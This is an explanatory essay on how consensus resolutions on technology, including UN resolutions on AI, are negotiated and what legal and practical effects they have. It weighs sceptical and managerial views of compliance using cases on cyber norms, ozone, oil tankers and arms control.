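# What consensus-adopted international technology resolutions have changed in practice

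## What a consensus resolution is and how its effects can be measured

A consensus resolution is a text that an international body adopts without a vote because no member state formally objects. Since the 1960s, governments have used these resolutions to set expectations about new technologies, including satellites, biological research, fishing gear, computer networks and artificial intelligence (AI). Most are not legally binding. Their effect on law and conduct is disputed and varies by field.

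The question matters for AI because most international agreements on it are non-binding. The main exception is a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, adopted its first general resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024 (UN News, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). That July it adopted a second, proposed by China in response to the widening gap in AI technology between developed and developing countries. Both resolutions cover only civilian uses, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms of a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, again without a vote (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, voting record, 2025). In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles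 economic questions, split over a Russian draft on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions.

### How states reach consensus

At the UN, "consensus" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs takes it to mean adoption "without formal objection and vote", according to a secretariat note on decision-making from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2007). A government that dislikes a paragraph can record its reservation and still let the text pass.

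Negotiations begin with a sponsor's draft. In the Second Committee, the sponsor is often the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. One or two diplomats act as facilitators and lead informal consultations, in which delegations go through the draft line by line and put disputed words in square brackets. Some brackets remain when the negotiation ends. In 1972, the trade law commission could not agree on parts of a draft convention on time limits for claims in international sales, so it left them in brackets for a later diplomatic conference and held no vote.

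Delegations can disagree over two or three words in a resolution. In 2025 the Second Committee considered a text on the negotiation of a UN tax convention. The facilitator proposed that the Assembly welcome the discussions held so far, but the final version welcomed the progress made. Singapore abstained, objecting that the negotiators had not yet produced anything that could be cited as progress. The European Union also abstained.

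Once few brackets remain, the chair or facilitator circulates a compromise with a deadline. If no delegation objects in time, the text stands. Diplomats call this the silence procedure, and an objection "breaks silence". A United Nations transcript of the committee's meeting on 25 November 2025 shows how the process can fail. The United Kingdom had broken silence on five paragraphs of a trade resolution, but all five stayed in the text. Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, complained that sponsors had taken texts back from the facilitators after the silence period and rewritten them alone. The three countries abstained for that reason.

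If the compromise holds, the chair announces that the body appears ready to adopt the text without a vote and waits for objections. A single objection prevents adoption by consensus, but the text can still be put to a vote. UN lawyers hold that any member may demand a vote and that the body must then hold one, even if the majority would rather not. Consensus is therefore a custom in the Assembly and gives no state a veto. A few bodies have rules that allow decisions only by consensus, so a single participant can block a decision and, in a phrase UNCITRAL repeats, "hold the others to ransom".

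A resolution approved by a committee is still a draft. The full Assembly makes the final decision, usually some weeks later. According to the United Nations, the Second Committee sent the Assembly 39 draft resolutions and two draft decisions in the 2024 session. The Russian AI draft was due to go to the Assembly in December 2026.

Countries can use statements made around the time of adoption to object to parts of a resolution without blocking it. On one afternoon in November 2024, the Second Committee approved 15 drafts, all but one without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions including on Eradicating Rural Poverty*. Argentina, Colombia, Israel and Russia dissociated themselves from some of the wording, but the drafts still passed. Türkiye joined the consensus on a resolution about the Caribbean Sea while rejecting its references to the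 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

A year later Argentina explained its position in more detail. It dissociated itself from every paragraph that did not fit its foreign policy, promised to send the chair a list, and described the UN's 2030 development agenda as a set of non-binding aspirations that each state may interpret freely. By then the committee was reaching consensus less often, and one resolution after another went to a recorded vote that morning. The next day Argentina went beyond dissociation and joined the United States in voting against the committee's text on information and communications technologies for development, which passed by 174 to 2 with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). In 2023 the committee had approved its text on that subject by consensus, according to the United Nations'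 *Second Committee Approves 16 Resolutions, including on Achieving Gender Equality*.

Dissociation lets a government avoid the blame for blocking a text and later maintain that it never accepted the paragraph it objected to. It also makes the meaning of "consensus" less definite. UN lawyers distinguish a text that delegations merely allowed through "without a vote" from one that they built together and adopted expressly "by consensus". States sometimes disagree about which of these happened. After the trade law commission's report called a decision on a paragraph about arbitration unanimous, African members insisted in 1973 that there had been no consensus, because they had reserved their position on the paragraph.

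### What legal force the texts have

A text's legal status depends on the body that adopts it and the powers states have given that body, not on how it is adopted. A recommendation is not binding even if every state accepts it, while a narrow vote is enough to pass some binding decisions.

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except for decisions on the UN's budget and internal affairs. The Security Council, a separate body of 15 states, can bind all members. The Assembly often endorses texts that others have drafted. In 2015, for example, a group of experts from 20 governments agreed on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and that December the Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. This gave the report the backing of the whole membership but created no legal duty to follow it.

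Decisions of treaty meetings are closer to law. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, meet roughly every five years to review it, and the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity meet about every two. The treaties bind their members, but the meetings' decisions generally do not, unless the treaty grants the meeting that power. A decision can still record the members' agreement on what their treaty means, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take that agreement into account.

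Technical guidelines from a UN committee have the lowest formal standing of all. The 2007 space debris guidelines from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space expressly state that they are not legally binding. A country's regulator can still make them binding there by writing them into launch licences.

Some non-binding texts come with binding procedural duties. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Member states do not have to follow it, but UNESCO's constitution requires them to submit such recommendations to their competent national authorities within a year.

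A resolution can also serve in court as evidence of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states in general. Custom requires a settled practice and a belief among states that the law requires that practice, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. A resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can help show what states believe the law to be. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that judging this requires looking at the resolution's content and the conditions of its adoption. The court found that a series of Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish *opinio juris*, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Consensus therefore has some legal value as evidence, but less when states say on adoption that the text is voluntary, which is common with technology texts, or when the states most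 concerned dissociate themselves from it.

### Breadth, depth and binding force

International agreements vary independently in binding force, breadth and depth, though debates often confuse the three. Binding force is the legal question just described. Breadth is how many states accept a text, and which ones. Depth is how far the text requires those states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

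The Paris Agreement on climate change is a binding treaty, but its binding core is fairly shallow because each country chooses its own emissions target and the treaty does not oblige it to hit that target. In 1991 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on driftnets, the very long nets that fishing fleets let hang in the open ocean. The resolution bound nobody, but it called for an end to large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of 1992. This was a very deep request for fleets that depended on driftnets, though it had no depth for a landlocked country.

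Depth and useful breadth both depend on which states are asked. In the 2025 vote on information technologies, 174 states voted in favour and two against, but one of those two was the United States, home to several of the leading AI developers. A consensus text formally has the greatest breadth, but it loses a little each time a state dissociates itself from a paragraph. Whether states accept consensus texts mainly because they are shallow is a separate question.

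These are the main texts whose effects are at issue:

| Year | Text | Body | Manner of adoption | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Declaration of legal principles for outer space | UN General Assembly | Unanimous | Make no territorial claims in space; accept responsibility for national space activities |
| 1986, extended 1991 | Confidence-building measures | Review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention | Consensus | Exchange information every year on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and, from 1991, past weapons programmes |
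| 1991 | Driftnet resolution | UN General Assembly | Without a vote | Stop large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of 1992 |
| 2000 | Decision on seeds engineered to be sterile | Conference of the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity | Consensus | Approve no field tests until adequate scientific data can justify them |
| 2007 | Space debris guidelines | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space; the Assembly endorsed them | Consensus | Avoid break-ups in orbit; clear crowded orbits after a mission ends |
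| 2015 | Cyber norms | Group of experts from 20 states; the Assembly endorsed its report | Consensus, then without a vote | Do not damage other states' critical infrastructure in peacetime; help states under attack |
| 2019 | AI principles | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | Consensus | Promote transparent, robust and accountable AI |
| 2021 | Recommendation on the ethics of AI | UNESCO | Consensus | Assess ethical impact; do not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
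| 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom | Agreement of 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on identifying the risks of the most capable AI models |
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN General Assembly | Without a vote | Develop safe AI that respects human rights; narrow digital divides |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly | Without a vote | Help developing countries gain access to AI |
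| August 2025 | Resolution on the AI panel and dialogue | UN General Assembly | Without a vote | Set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue |
| November 2026 | Draft on AI governance | Second Committee of the General Assembly | Vote: 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions | Affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI |

### Levels of change and the counterfactual

A resolution's effects can appear in new institutions, national rules, reporting, conduct, and the harm that prompted the text. Evidence is easiest to find for institutions. The scientific panel on AI exists because the Assembly created it, so the cause is clear without statistics. National rules also provide evidence, especially where a law or licence condition cites the resolution. Reports can be counted, but counting them doesn't show whether they are accurate.

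Conduct is harder to judge. States conceal much of what they do in cyberspace and in military laboratories, although radar can track a dead satellite. Harm is the hardest to judge because many other things affect it. The number of collisions in orbit, for example, also depends on how many satellites companies launch, how much solar activity thickens the upper atmosphere, and luck. A change at one level doesn't guarantee a change at the next, because a government can set up an office and file a report every year without changing its conduct.

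Measuring a text's effect requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if states had never adopted it. The effect is the difference between that and what did happen, which is not the same as compliance. Suppose that 150 states agree that delivery drones should not fly above 200 metres, but insurers already refuse to cover any flight above 120 metres and every operator keeps to that limit. If inspectors find no drone above 200 metres five years later, compliance is perfect even though the agreement has changed nothing. If the states had instead chosen 60 metres and only half of the operators had come down to that height, compliance would have been poor but the effect large.

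When every state accepts a resolution by consensus on the same day, there is no comparison group, which makes it harder to estimate what would have happened without it. Historians and political scientists have to rely on substitutes for that comparison. They can check whether the change began before the resolution, look in national laws and cabinet papers for signs that officials acted because of it, or compare the states that embraced it with those that dissociated themselves from it.

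Each substitute can mislead. States that embrace a text may have already planned the measures in it, in which case comparing them with other states overstates its effect. A before-and-after comparison from the date of adoption can understate the effect, because companies that expect a rule sometimes adapt while diplomats are still negotiating. A text may also have helped even if the problem got worse. If the amount of debris in orbit doubles in the decade after a guideline while the number of launches grows tenfold, the guideline may have prevented a good deal of debris.

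## The case that states agree only to what costs them little

Sceptics about consensus texts start with how states negotiate them. In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious program". Under this law, if a measure needs the consent of every significant party, and the parties judge it purely on its merits, they will do only as much as the least enthusiastic party accepts.

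Suppose five countries share a river and negotiate a common cut in the waste they discharge into it. The largest cuts they would accept are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 5 per cent. At least one country opposes any figure above 5 per cent, so they settle on 5, even though four of the five would have accepted 20.

In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz trace the law to three assumptions: every party must agree, governments act on the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses. In practice, the four willing countries might pay the fifth to accept 20 per cent, or threaten to shut it out of something else it wants. Underdal accepted that this happens but thought international decision-making still favours opponents of new action. In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real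 veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect without the United States.

Negotiators use consensus more often than their rules require. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce a count of decision rules in international environmental agreements. The formal rule was unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but in practice negotiators decided that way in 79 per cent.

The General Assembly also tries to adopt texts by consensus, although a reluctant state cannot block a text there. In March 2026, after six months of talks aimed at consensus, Russia demanded a vote on a resolution about reviewing the UN's workload. It passed by 168 to 4, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Underdal's law therefore applies in the Assembly only where sponsors want the reluctant state's support more than they want stronger wording. Sponsors of technology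 resolutions often do, because the reluctant state may be the one with the satellites or laboratories.

### What high compliance can hide

By the 1990s many scholars of international law had concluded that governments generally keep their agreements, even with little threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this finding but doubted what others inferred from it.

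They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But her own orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. States similarly write the agreements that they later keep. A high rate of compliance may only mean that they chose easy ones, so it is hard to interpret without a measure of the agreements' depth.

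### The incentive to cheat

Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. A small example shows how. Two countries share a lake, and each one's waste treatment benefits only its neighbour. They can choose between three agreements, with costs and benefits in millions of dollars a year:

| Agreement | Each country spends | Each gains from its neighbour's spending | Net benefit to each | Saved by cheating for one year | Suspension needed to deter cheating |
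|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 year |
| Deep | 20 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 5 years |
| Deepest | 200 | 208 | 8 | 200 | No length is enough |

Under the shallow agreement, a country that stops treating its waste for a year saves $2 million and still benefits from its neighbour's clean-up. If the neighbour then suspends the agreement for a year, the cheat loses $3 million, which is more than it saved. Under the deep agreement, a year of cheating saves $20 million, while each year of suspension costs the cheat only $5 million. The neighbour would have to suspend the agreement for at least five years to make cheating a loss.

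Both countries would be best off under the deepest agreement. But at an interest rate of 5 per cent, losing $8 million a year for ever is equivalent to losing $160 million today, which is less than the $200 million saved by cheating, so even a threat to end the agreement permanently would not deter cheating. If both governments can foresee this, they will probably settle for a shallower agreement.

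Downs and colleagues made a similar calculation for two countries that begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. To sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, each country had to threaten to suspend the agreement for two periods if the other cheated. Deeper cuts needed longer suspensions, and no threat of suspension could sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact ceiling depends on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern holds wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation.

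Enforcement can come from outside an agreement. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts as enforcement anything that makes cheating less attractive, such as a fine, a withheld loan or stalled talks on an unrelated subject. A willing government can therefore enforce a non-binding resolution, while a binding treaty may have no enforcement at all. Some agreements need none because no country gains by departing from them, as with common rules for bank transfers or emergencies at sea. A technology text that merely sets a shared format or a list of contacts may therefore work well without penalties.

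### What the treaty record shows

Downs and colleagues looked for agreements that demanded a lot without enforcement, and found few. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The second required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it.

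In trade, by contrast, deeper agreements came with stronger enforcement. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a dispute ruling needed consensus, so the losing side could block it. Under the World Trade Organization, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues think that without stronger protection against cheating, governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts in trade barriers negotiated at the same time.

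Oil tankers are a less clear case. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil as international rules allowed. A new convention then required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention could cost an operator $20,000 a day, and almost all owners complied. But an inspector can see a missing tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, so easier detection may have mattered as much as the penalty.

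Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement across a set of environmental agreements. This strong association fits the theory, but it does not show which came first, since governments already committed to large changes may also be more willing to accept penalties.

The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are the hardest for the sceptics to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the later START treaty cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent, without provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the cuts are measured against the earlier behaviour of a Soviet political system that had since disappeared. This argument is less convincing for the intermediate-range treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

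### The managerial reply

The sceptics' main target was the "managerial" school of Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who saw poor compliance mostly as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally try to keep their agreements, though they admit that neither this view nor its opposite can be proved statistically. They argue that deliberate breaches are rare, and that governments more often fail to comply because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the means, or social and economic changes take longer than the agreement allows.

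The Montreal Protocol is their best example of missing capacity. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their yearly CFC consumption. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts found that they lacked the technical knowledge to collect the figures. Training might have produced the data where fines would not.

Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for noncompliance. GATT prohibited import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. The wording left room for this, but the government was clearly looking for a way around the rule. Chayes and Chayes also acknowledge that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the international whaling convention fully observed their catch quotas, but the whale population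 crashed because the quotas were too high.

Defenders' best reply to the sceptics is that a weak agreement can lead to a stronger one. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 per cent cut in CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase the chemicals out completely by that date. Europe's agreement on cross-border air pollution began in 1979 as a general promise to cooperate, and limits followed on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988.

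Both sides therefore claim the ozone treaties as evidence. Downs and colleagues have a good case that the first cuts were cheap, but that doesn't explain why governments went on to a complete phase-out. The order of events also doesn't prove that the weak convention caused the stronger rules. Scientists were becoming more certain about the damage in those years, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which is a form of enforcement.

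Chayes and Chayes extend their argument to non-binding texts. The Helsinki Final Act, which Western and communist governments signed in 1975, contained human rights commitments but created no legal duties. Chayes and Chayes believe the authority of such documents helped set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America. They do not test this claim, and the revolutions had many other causes.

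### Cyber norms and divided governments

Chayes and Chayes also thought preparing for negotiations makes compliance more likely, because the officials who must carry out an agreement help shape it. Before the ozone talks in Vienna, the US State Department cleared its position with nine other parts of the government, including the space agency and the budget office.

In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025), Devanny, who teaches war studies at King's College London, calls the eleven cyber norms of 2015 "perfunctory, self-evident truths". In his account, diplomats negotiate the norms line by line while military and intelligence agencies defend their freedom of action or carry on as before. He cites the security researcher Dave Aitel, who argued in 2017 that the real obstacle to limits on cyber operations is disagreement inside each government. A state that breaks the norms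 risks some embarrassment if others name it publicly, but Devanny sees little sign that this deters anyone.

He also argues that states routinely flout some of the norms, a claim that depends on the record of their cyber operations. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the norms are obvious, because states would have no trouble keeping norms that required nothing of them. A promise not to attack another country's power grid in peacetime sounds like common sense and is easy to endorse, but it is hard to keep because an intelligence agency has to give up a useful option.

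Downs and colleagues describe a different pattern. They expect governments to avoid agreements that members will continually violate, because negotiating them would waste time and effort. When a text is voluntary and breaking it has almost no consequences, governments have less reason to be careful about what they accept. The sceptical case therefore includes demanding texts that states ignore as well as easy ones that they follow.

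Devanny does credit cyber diplomacy with one tangible success, the programmes that help countries improve their digital defences. The managerial school recommends this kind of assistance. The programmes depend on donors, and he notes that the United States and the United Kingdom are cutting their spending on them.

### Meetings and reports

Resolutions also create work for the UN's staff, whether or not they affect governments. The UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (July 2025) examined this work as part of a wider attempt to save money. About 55 per cent of the resolutions and other documents that contain active mandates (instructions to UN bodies) include a request for a report.

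The secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, nearly 20 per cent more than in 1990. Reports to the main UN bodies now average around 11,300 words. The UN also supported 27,000 meetings that year. The meetings and reports cost over $360 million in direct expenses such as editing and translation, more than a tenth of the regular budget. That figure excludes the time staff spent on research and drafting.

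Few people read most UN reports. Nearly 65 per cent of them had fewer than 2,000 downloads each. One in five had fewer than 1,000, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025), which also quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as pointing out that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading".

Since 2010, more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been over 80 per cent identical to the previous version. More than 85 per cent of active mandates contain no instructions for reviewing or ending them. In 2024, over 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions asked for new work "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. That was more than four times the share in 2000. This fits the sceptical view well, since governments can agree to such requests at little expense.

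However, the figures cover every subject on the UN's agenda, and the review did not judge whether any mandate was worthwhile. Download counts are also weak evidence of influence. A technical report on satellites could have only a few hundred readers and still matter if they include the officials who license launches. The UN notes that small changes of wording can have large practical effects, and that repeated discussion can help establish norms.

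Governments have begun to respond through the resolution that Russia opposed in March 2026, which asks Guterres to identify inactive, duplicative or completed mandates by the end of March 2027. Hossain (2026) reports in *UN80* that it also provides for a public register of mandates and for review clauses in new ones. A similar effort in 2006 achieved little, and the problems it identified have since grown worse.

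### What would prove the sceptics wrong

If the sceptics are right, consensus texts should produce many institutions and reports but few changes in conduct. Any change in conduct should have started before the text or had another cause, such as a cheaper alternative or a threat of sanctions. Downs and colleagues themselves say that technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They also suspect that large memberships lead to shallow agreements, but say they don't know whether this is true.

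This argument can become circular. If states keep to a text, a sceptic can say that it must have required little change, and if they break it, that nobody enforced it. To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the burden of a text before they look at its results. They can base the estimate on the size of the fleet or industry that would have to change, or on the objections that companies and ministries raised during the negotiations.

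The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be that capable states changed their conduct, without sanctions, after adopting a text that asked them to give up something valuable, with signs that officials were acting on the text. If sanctions produced the change, the argument about enforcement would survive, but the claim that states agree only to texts that ask little of them would not. A shallow text that led to deeper ones would support Chayes and Chayes, provided the later texts grew out of the first and were not simply a response to new science or lower costs.

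## The case that consensus texts change practice slowly

Defenders of consensus texts concede that a resolution rarely changes much in the year after its adoption. They expect effects later, when officials write its wording into rules, forms and training courses, or when critics quote it to a government that never meant to follow it. They also see a shallow text as often the only starting point available to rival governments.

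### Why governments avoid binding themselves

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why non-binding agreements appeal to governments. They call an agreement "hard" when its obligations are precise and legally binding and a third party, such as a court, can interpret and apply them. An agreement becomes softer as any of these features weakens. Hard agreements make governments' promises more credible, but they are difficult to negotiate, leave governments with less control, and require them to settle details while they know little about the problem.

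Suppose a government would gain $40 million a year from a common safety rule for a new kind of machine. Applying the rule will cost either $10 million or $100 million a year, and nobody can estimate the odds. Under a binding rule, the government could lose a net $60 million a year. Under a voluntary one, it can drop the rule if the cost turns out to be high, at a loss to its reputation worth perhaps $5 million. A cautious government will accept the voluntary rule and refuse the binding one. Its partners can also drop the voluntary rule, so each government can rely less on the others.

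While a voluntary rule is in use, governments learn how burdensome it is and may change their minds about what they want. Abbott and Snidal think the advantages of hard law then move an agreement in that direction, but governments' reluctance to give up control works against this. They therefore expect a mixture of hard and soft law to persist. Their examples illustrate the theory but do not test it.

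Governments also choose voluntary texts because they disagree. For more than two decades, Russia and China have sought a binding treaty on cybersecurity, mainly to constrain the United States and its allies, according to *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*. The United States did not want to limit its freedom of action. More time and information will not necessarily turn a voluntary text into law when governments want different things.

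### How an expectation spreads

Adopting a resolution settles only its wording. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, argue that diplomats spend too much time on what norms should say and too little on how they take hold. They divide a norm into four parts: a group, a kind of conduct, a reason for regarding that conduct as proper, and a shared expectation that members of the group will follow it. Diplomats can write the first three into a resolution, but the shared expectation exists only if members believe that others hold it too.

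Most norms need a promoter. In the 1990s, campaigners persuaded governments to see landmines as weapons that killed civilians years after a war had ended, rather than as ordinary defensive equipment. If enough states adopt a norm, it may reach a tipping point and spread quickly, though Finnemore and Hollis admit that nobody can forecast when. Promoters can offer rewards, threaten penalties, argue, or rely on governments' wish to belong to a group they value. A government that complies only for a reward will probably stop when the reward ends, unless compliance has become a habit by then.

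The promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking spread unusually fast. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, proposed it in a speech in May 2015. China agreed to it with the United States in September and with the United Kingdom in October, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed it in November. Healey and Maurer (2016), in *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict*, credit hard diplomacy and the presidents' personal attention, among other causes, but also suggest that governments may have joined because they gave up little by promising. The promise did not come from the UN's cyber norms, and the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for such hacking the year before. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly an expectation can spread when a powerful state pushes it than of what consensus adds. Finnemore and Hollis warn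 that failure may be the most common outcome of attempts to create cyber norms.

### From wording to practice

An agreed definition saves regulators work. If two or three large markets adopt it, companies that sell in all of them have a reason to want the same wording elsewhere. This may happen with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI. TCP/IP, the common set of rules for sending data between computers, is voluntary, but a network that doesn't use it cannot join the internet.

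Governments can converge on a rule without agreeing on its purpose. Finnemore and Hollis cite the norm that people who find a software security flaw should disclose it responsibly. Companies follow it to protect their profits, some researchers to earn a bounty, and states to protect their own networks. Consensus texts suit this kind of agreement because delegations have to accept the wording but don't have to give their reasons.

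An international text has more force once someone attaches a consequence to ignoring it. Regulators can do this through a statute or a licence, as some have with the space debris guidelines, and private companies can do it too. Research by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell suggests that the ballast-tank rules for oil tankers achieved near-universal compliance because shipbuilders and classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, made sure that new tankers had the tanks. An owner without the right certificate could not get the necessary insurance. Sceptics give part of the credit to ports' power to detain ships, but ports rarely used it. The tanker rules were part of a treaty, but an insurer can demand compliance with a voluntary standard just as easily.

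Reporting requirements affect practice through officials' jobs. A government that agrees to send an annual report has to assign someone to write it, and that official needs figures from other ministries and contacts abroad. Finnemore and Hollis expect such routines, together with professional training, to sustain a norm after the original pressure has gone. However, a report that nobody reads gives its author little influence. Victor (2000) found in *Enforcing International Law* that most environmental treaties require countries to report on themselves, but that hardly anyone checks the quality of the data or does much with it.

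A text can also help people whom its signatories would rather ignore. The Soviet Union did not sincerely intend to keep the human rights commitments in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Activists founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, to hold governments to those commitments. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* attributes the Act's success to its regular review conferences, which drew international attention to the Soviet bloc's record and gave campaigners inside those countries something to organise around. A government that has endorsed a standard finds it awkward to call it foreign interference. Finnemore and Hollis call this entrapment. It depends on critics, at home or abroad, who are free to speak and can observe what the government does.

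Finally, diplomats can use a voluntary text as a draft for a treaty, as they did with the 1963 declaration on outer space. Michele Markoff, a US State Department official, told Healey and Maurer that cyber norms could be a precursor to customary law, which states might codify after some years. But a voluntary text can also compete with a binding one, and *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) includes antagonism among the possible relations between the two. When Russia proposed a binding cyber treaty, the United States promoted an alternative that led to five unanimous Assembly resolutions on a "culture of cybersecurity". Those resolutions emphasised better defences, whereas Russia wanted limits on weapons.

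### Environmental promises in the 1980s and 1990s

The best-known evidence for non-binding texts comes from a project at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff published its results in 1998 as *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*. The contributors studied in detail agreements on wildlife, the ozone layer, the Baltic and North Seas, European air pollution, and trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. They examined how governments reviewed one another's performance and what each country did to carry out its commitments.

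Like other scholars of the period, the editors found high compliance with binding commitments, but they did not treat it as proof of success. Governments are careful about what they promise in a treaty and may promise little for fear of breaching it. Non-binding instruments sometimes changed conduct more because governments were willing to promise more in them.

Suppose an environment minister is certain her country can cut a pollutant by 20 per cent, and thinks 50 per cent is possible with luck. Her lawyers advise her to accept no more than 20 per cent in a treaty, and the country would meet that target exactly. Suppose she instead promises 50 per cent in a voluntary declaration, and the country manages 35. She has broken her promise, but the cut is three-quarters larger than it would have been under the treaty.

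Victor returned to the comparison in his book *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). In a passage quoted in the blog post *Binding vs. non-binding treaties* (2011), he cites three cases where governments used binding and non-binding instruments side by side: North Sea pollution, Baltic pollution, and acid rain in Europe. He judges that the non-binding rules "proved much more effective". The post adds that states are still more likely to comply with binding rules, as the minister's example would suggest.

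These cases are useful because they compare treaties and non-binding promises on the same problem and among much the same countries. But the promises operated alongside the treaties, so the treaties may account for some of their success. The project also found that regular review of each country's performance helped, and a resolution without any review would lack that benefit. The agreements also covered small groups of neighbouring countries, many of them democracies with active environmental movements. Victor argues that in such countries public pressure and the courts can enforce an international commitment domestically. A General Assembly resolution also covers governments that face no such pressure from the public or the courts.

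### Statistical tests of binding form

Statistical studies have not settled whether making an obligation legally binding improves results. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, a review of the question, describes studies comparing hard and soft obligations as "equivocal". It puts more weight on precise wording and on a way of dealing with countries that fall short.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* is the broadest assessment, but it covers only treaties. It reports exceptions for trade and finance and for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Because governments have negotiated more than 250,000 treaties, the finding seriously challenges the idea that making a text binding is enough to change practice. It does not show that voluntary texts do better, and the exception for enforcement supports sceptics of voluntary texts.

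Climate policy allows a rough comparison. Economists found that countries that signed either the binding Kyoto Protocol or the non-binding Copenhagen Accord reduced their emissions significantly relative to non-signatories. The 2009 climate conference had failed to adopt the Accord by consensus. Countries with numerical targets cut their emissions further. The economists could not yet detect an effect from the Paris Agreement. However, the countries that signed these agreements may already have been planning cuts.

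Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) studied ambitious goals with little legal force, such as limiting global warming to 1.5°C. They assembled a dataset of nearly 700 environmental agreements, identified six ways such goals might alter policy, and used case studies to estimate the effects. They note that few earlier studies had examined these goals in environmental agreements, although a large literature credits similar goals with influencing human rights and development.

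The effect of legal form is also hard to isolate. The Stimson Center's *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* points out that binding environmental treaties contain many duties too vague or conditional to bind anyone. A researcher who codes each agreement as "binding" or "non-binding" may therefore be measuring differences in precision, review or subject matter rather than legal form.

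### Whether powerful states would have acted anyway

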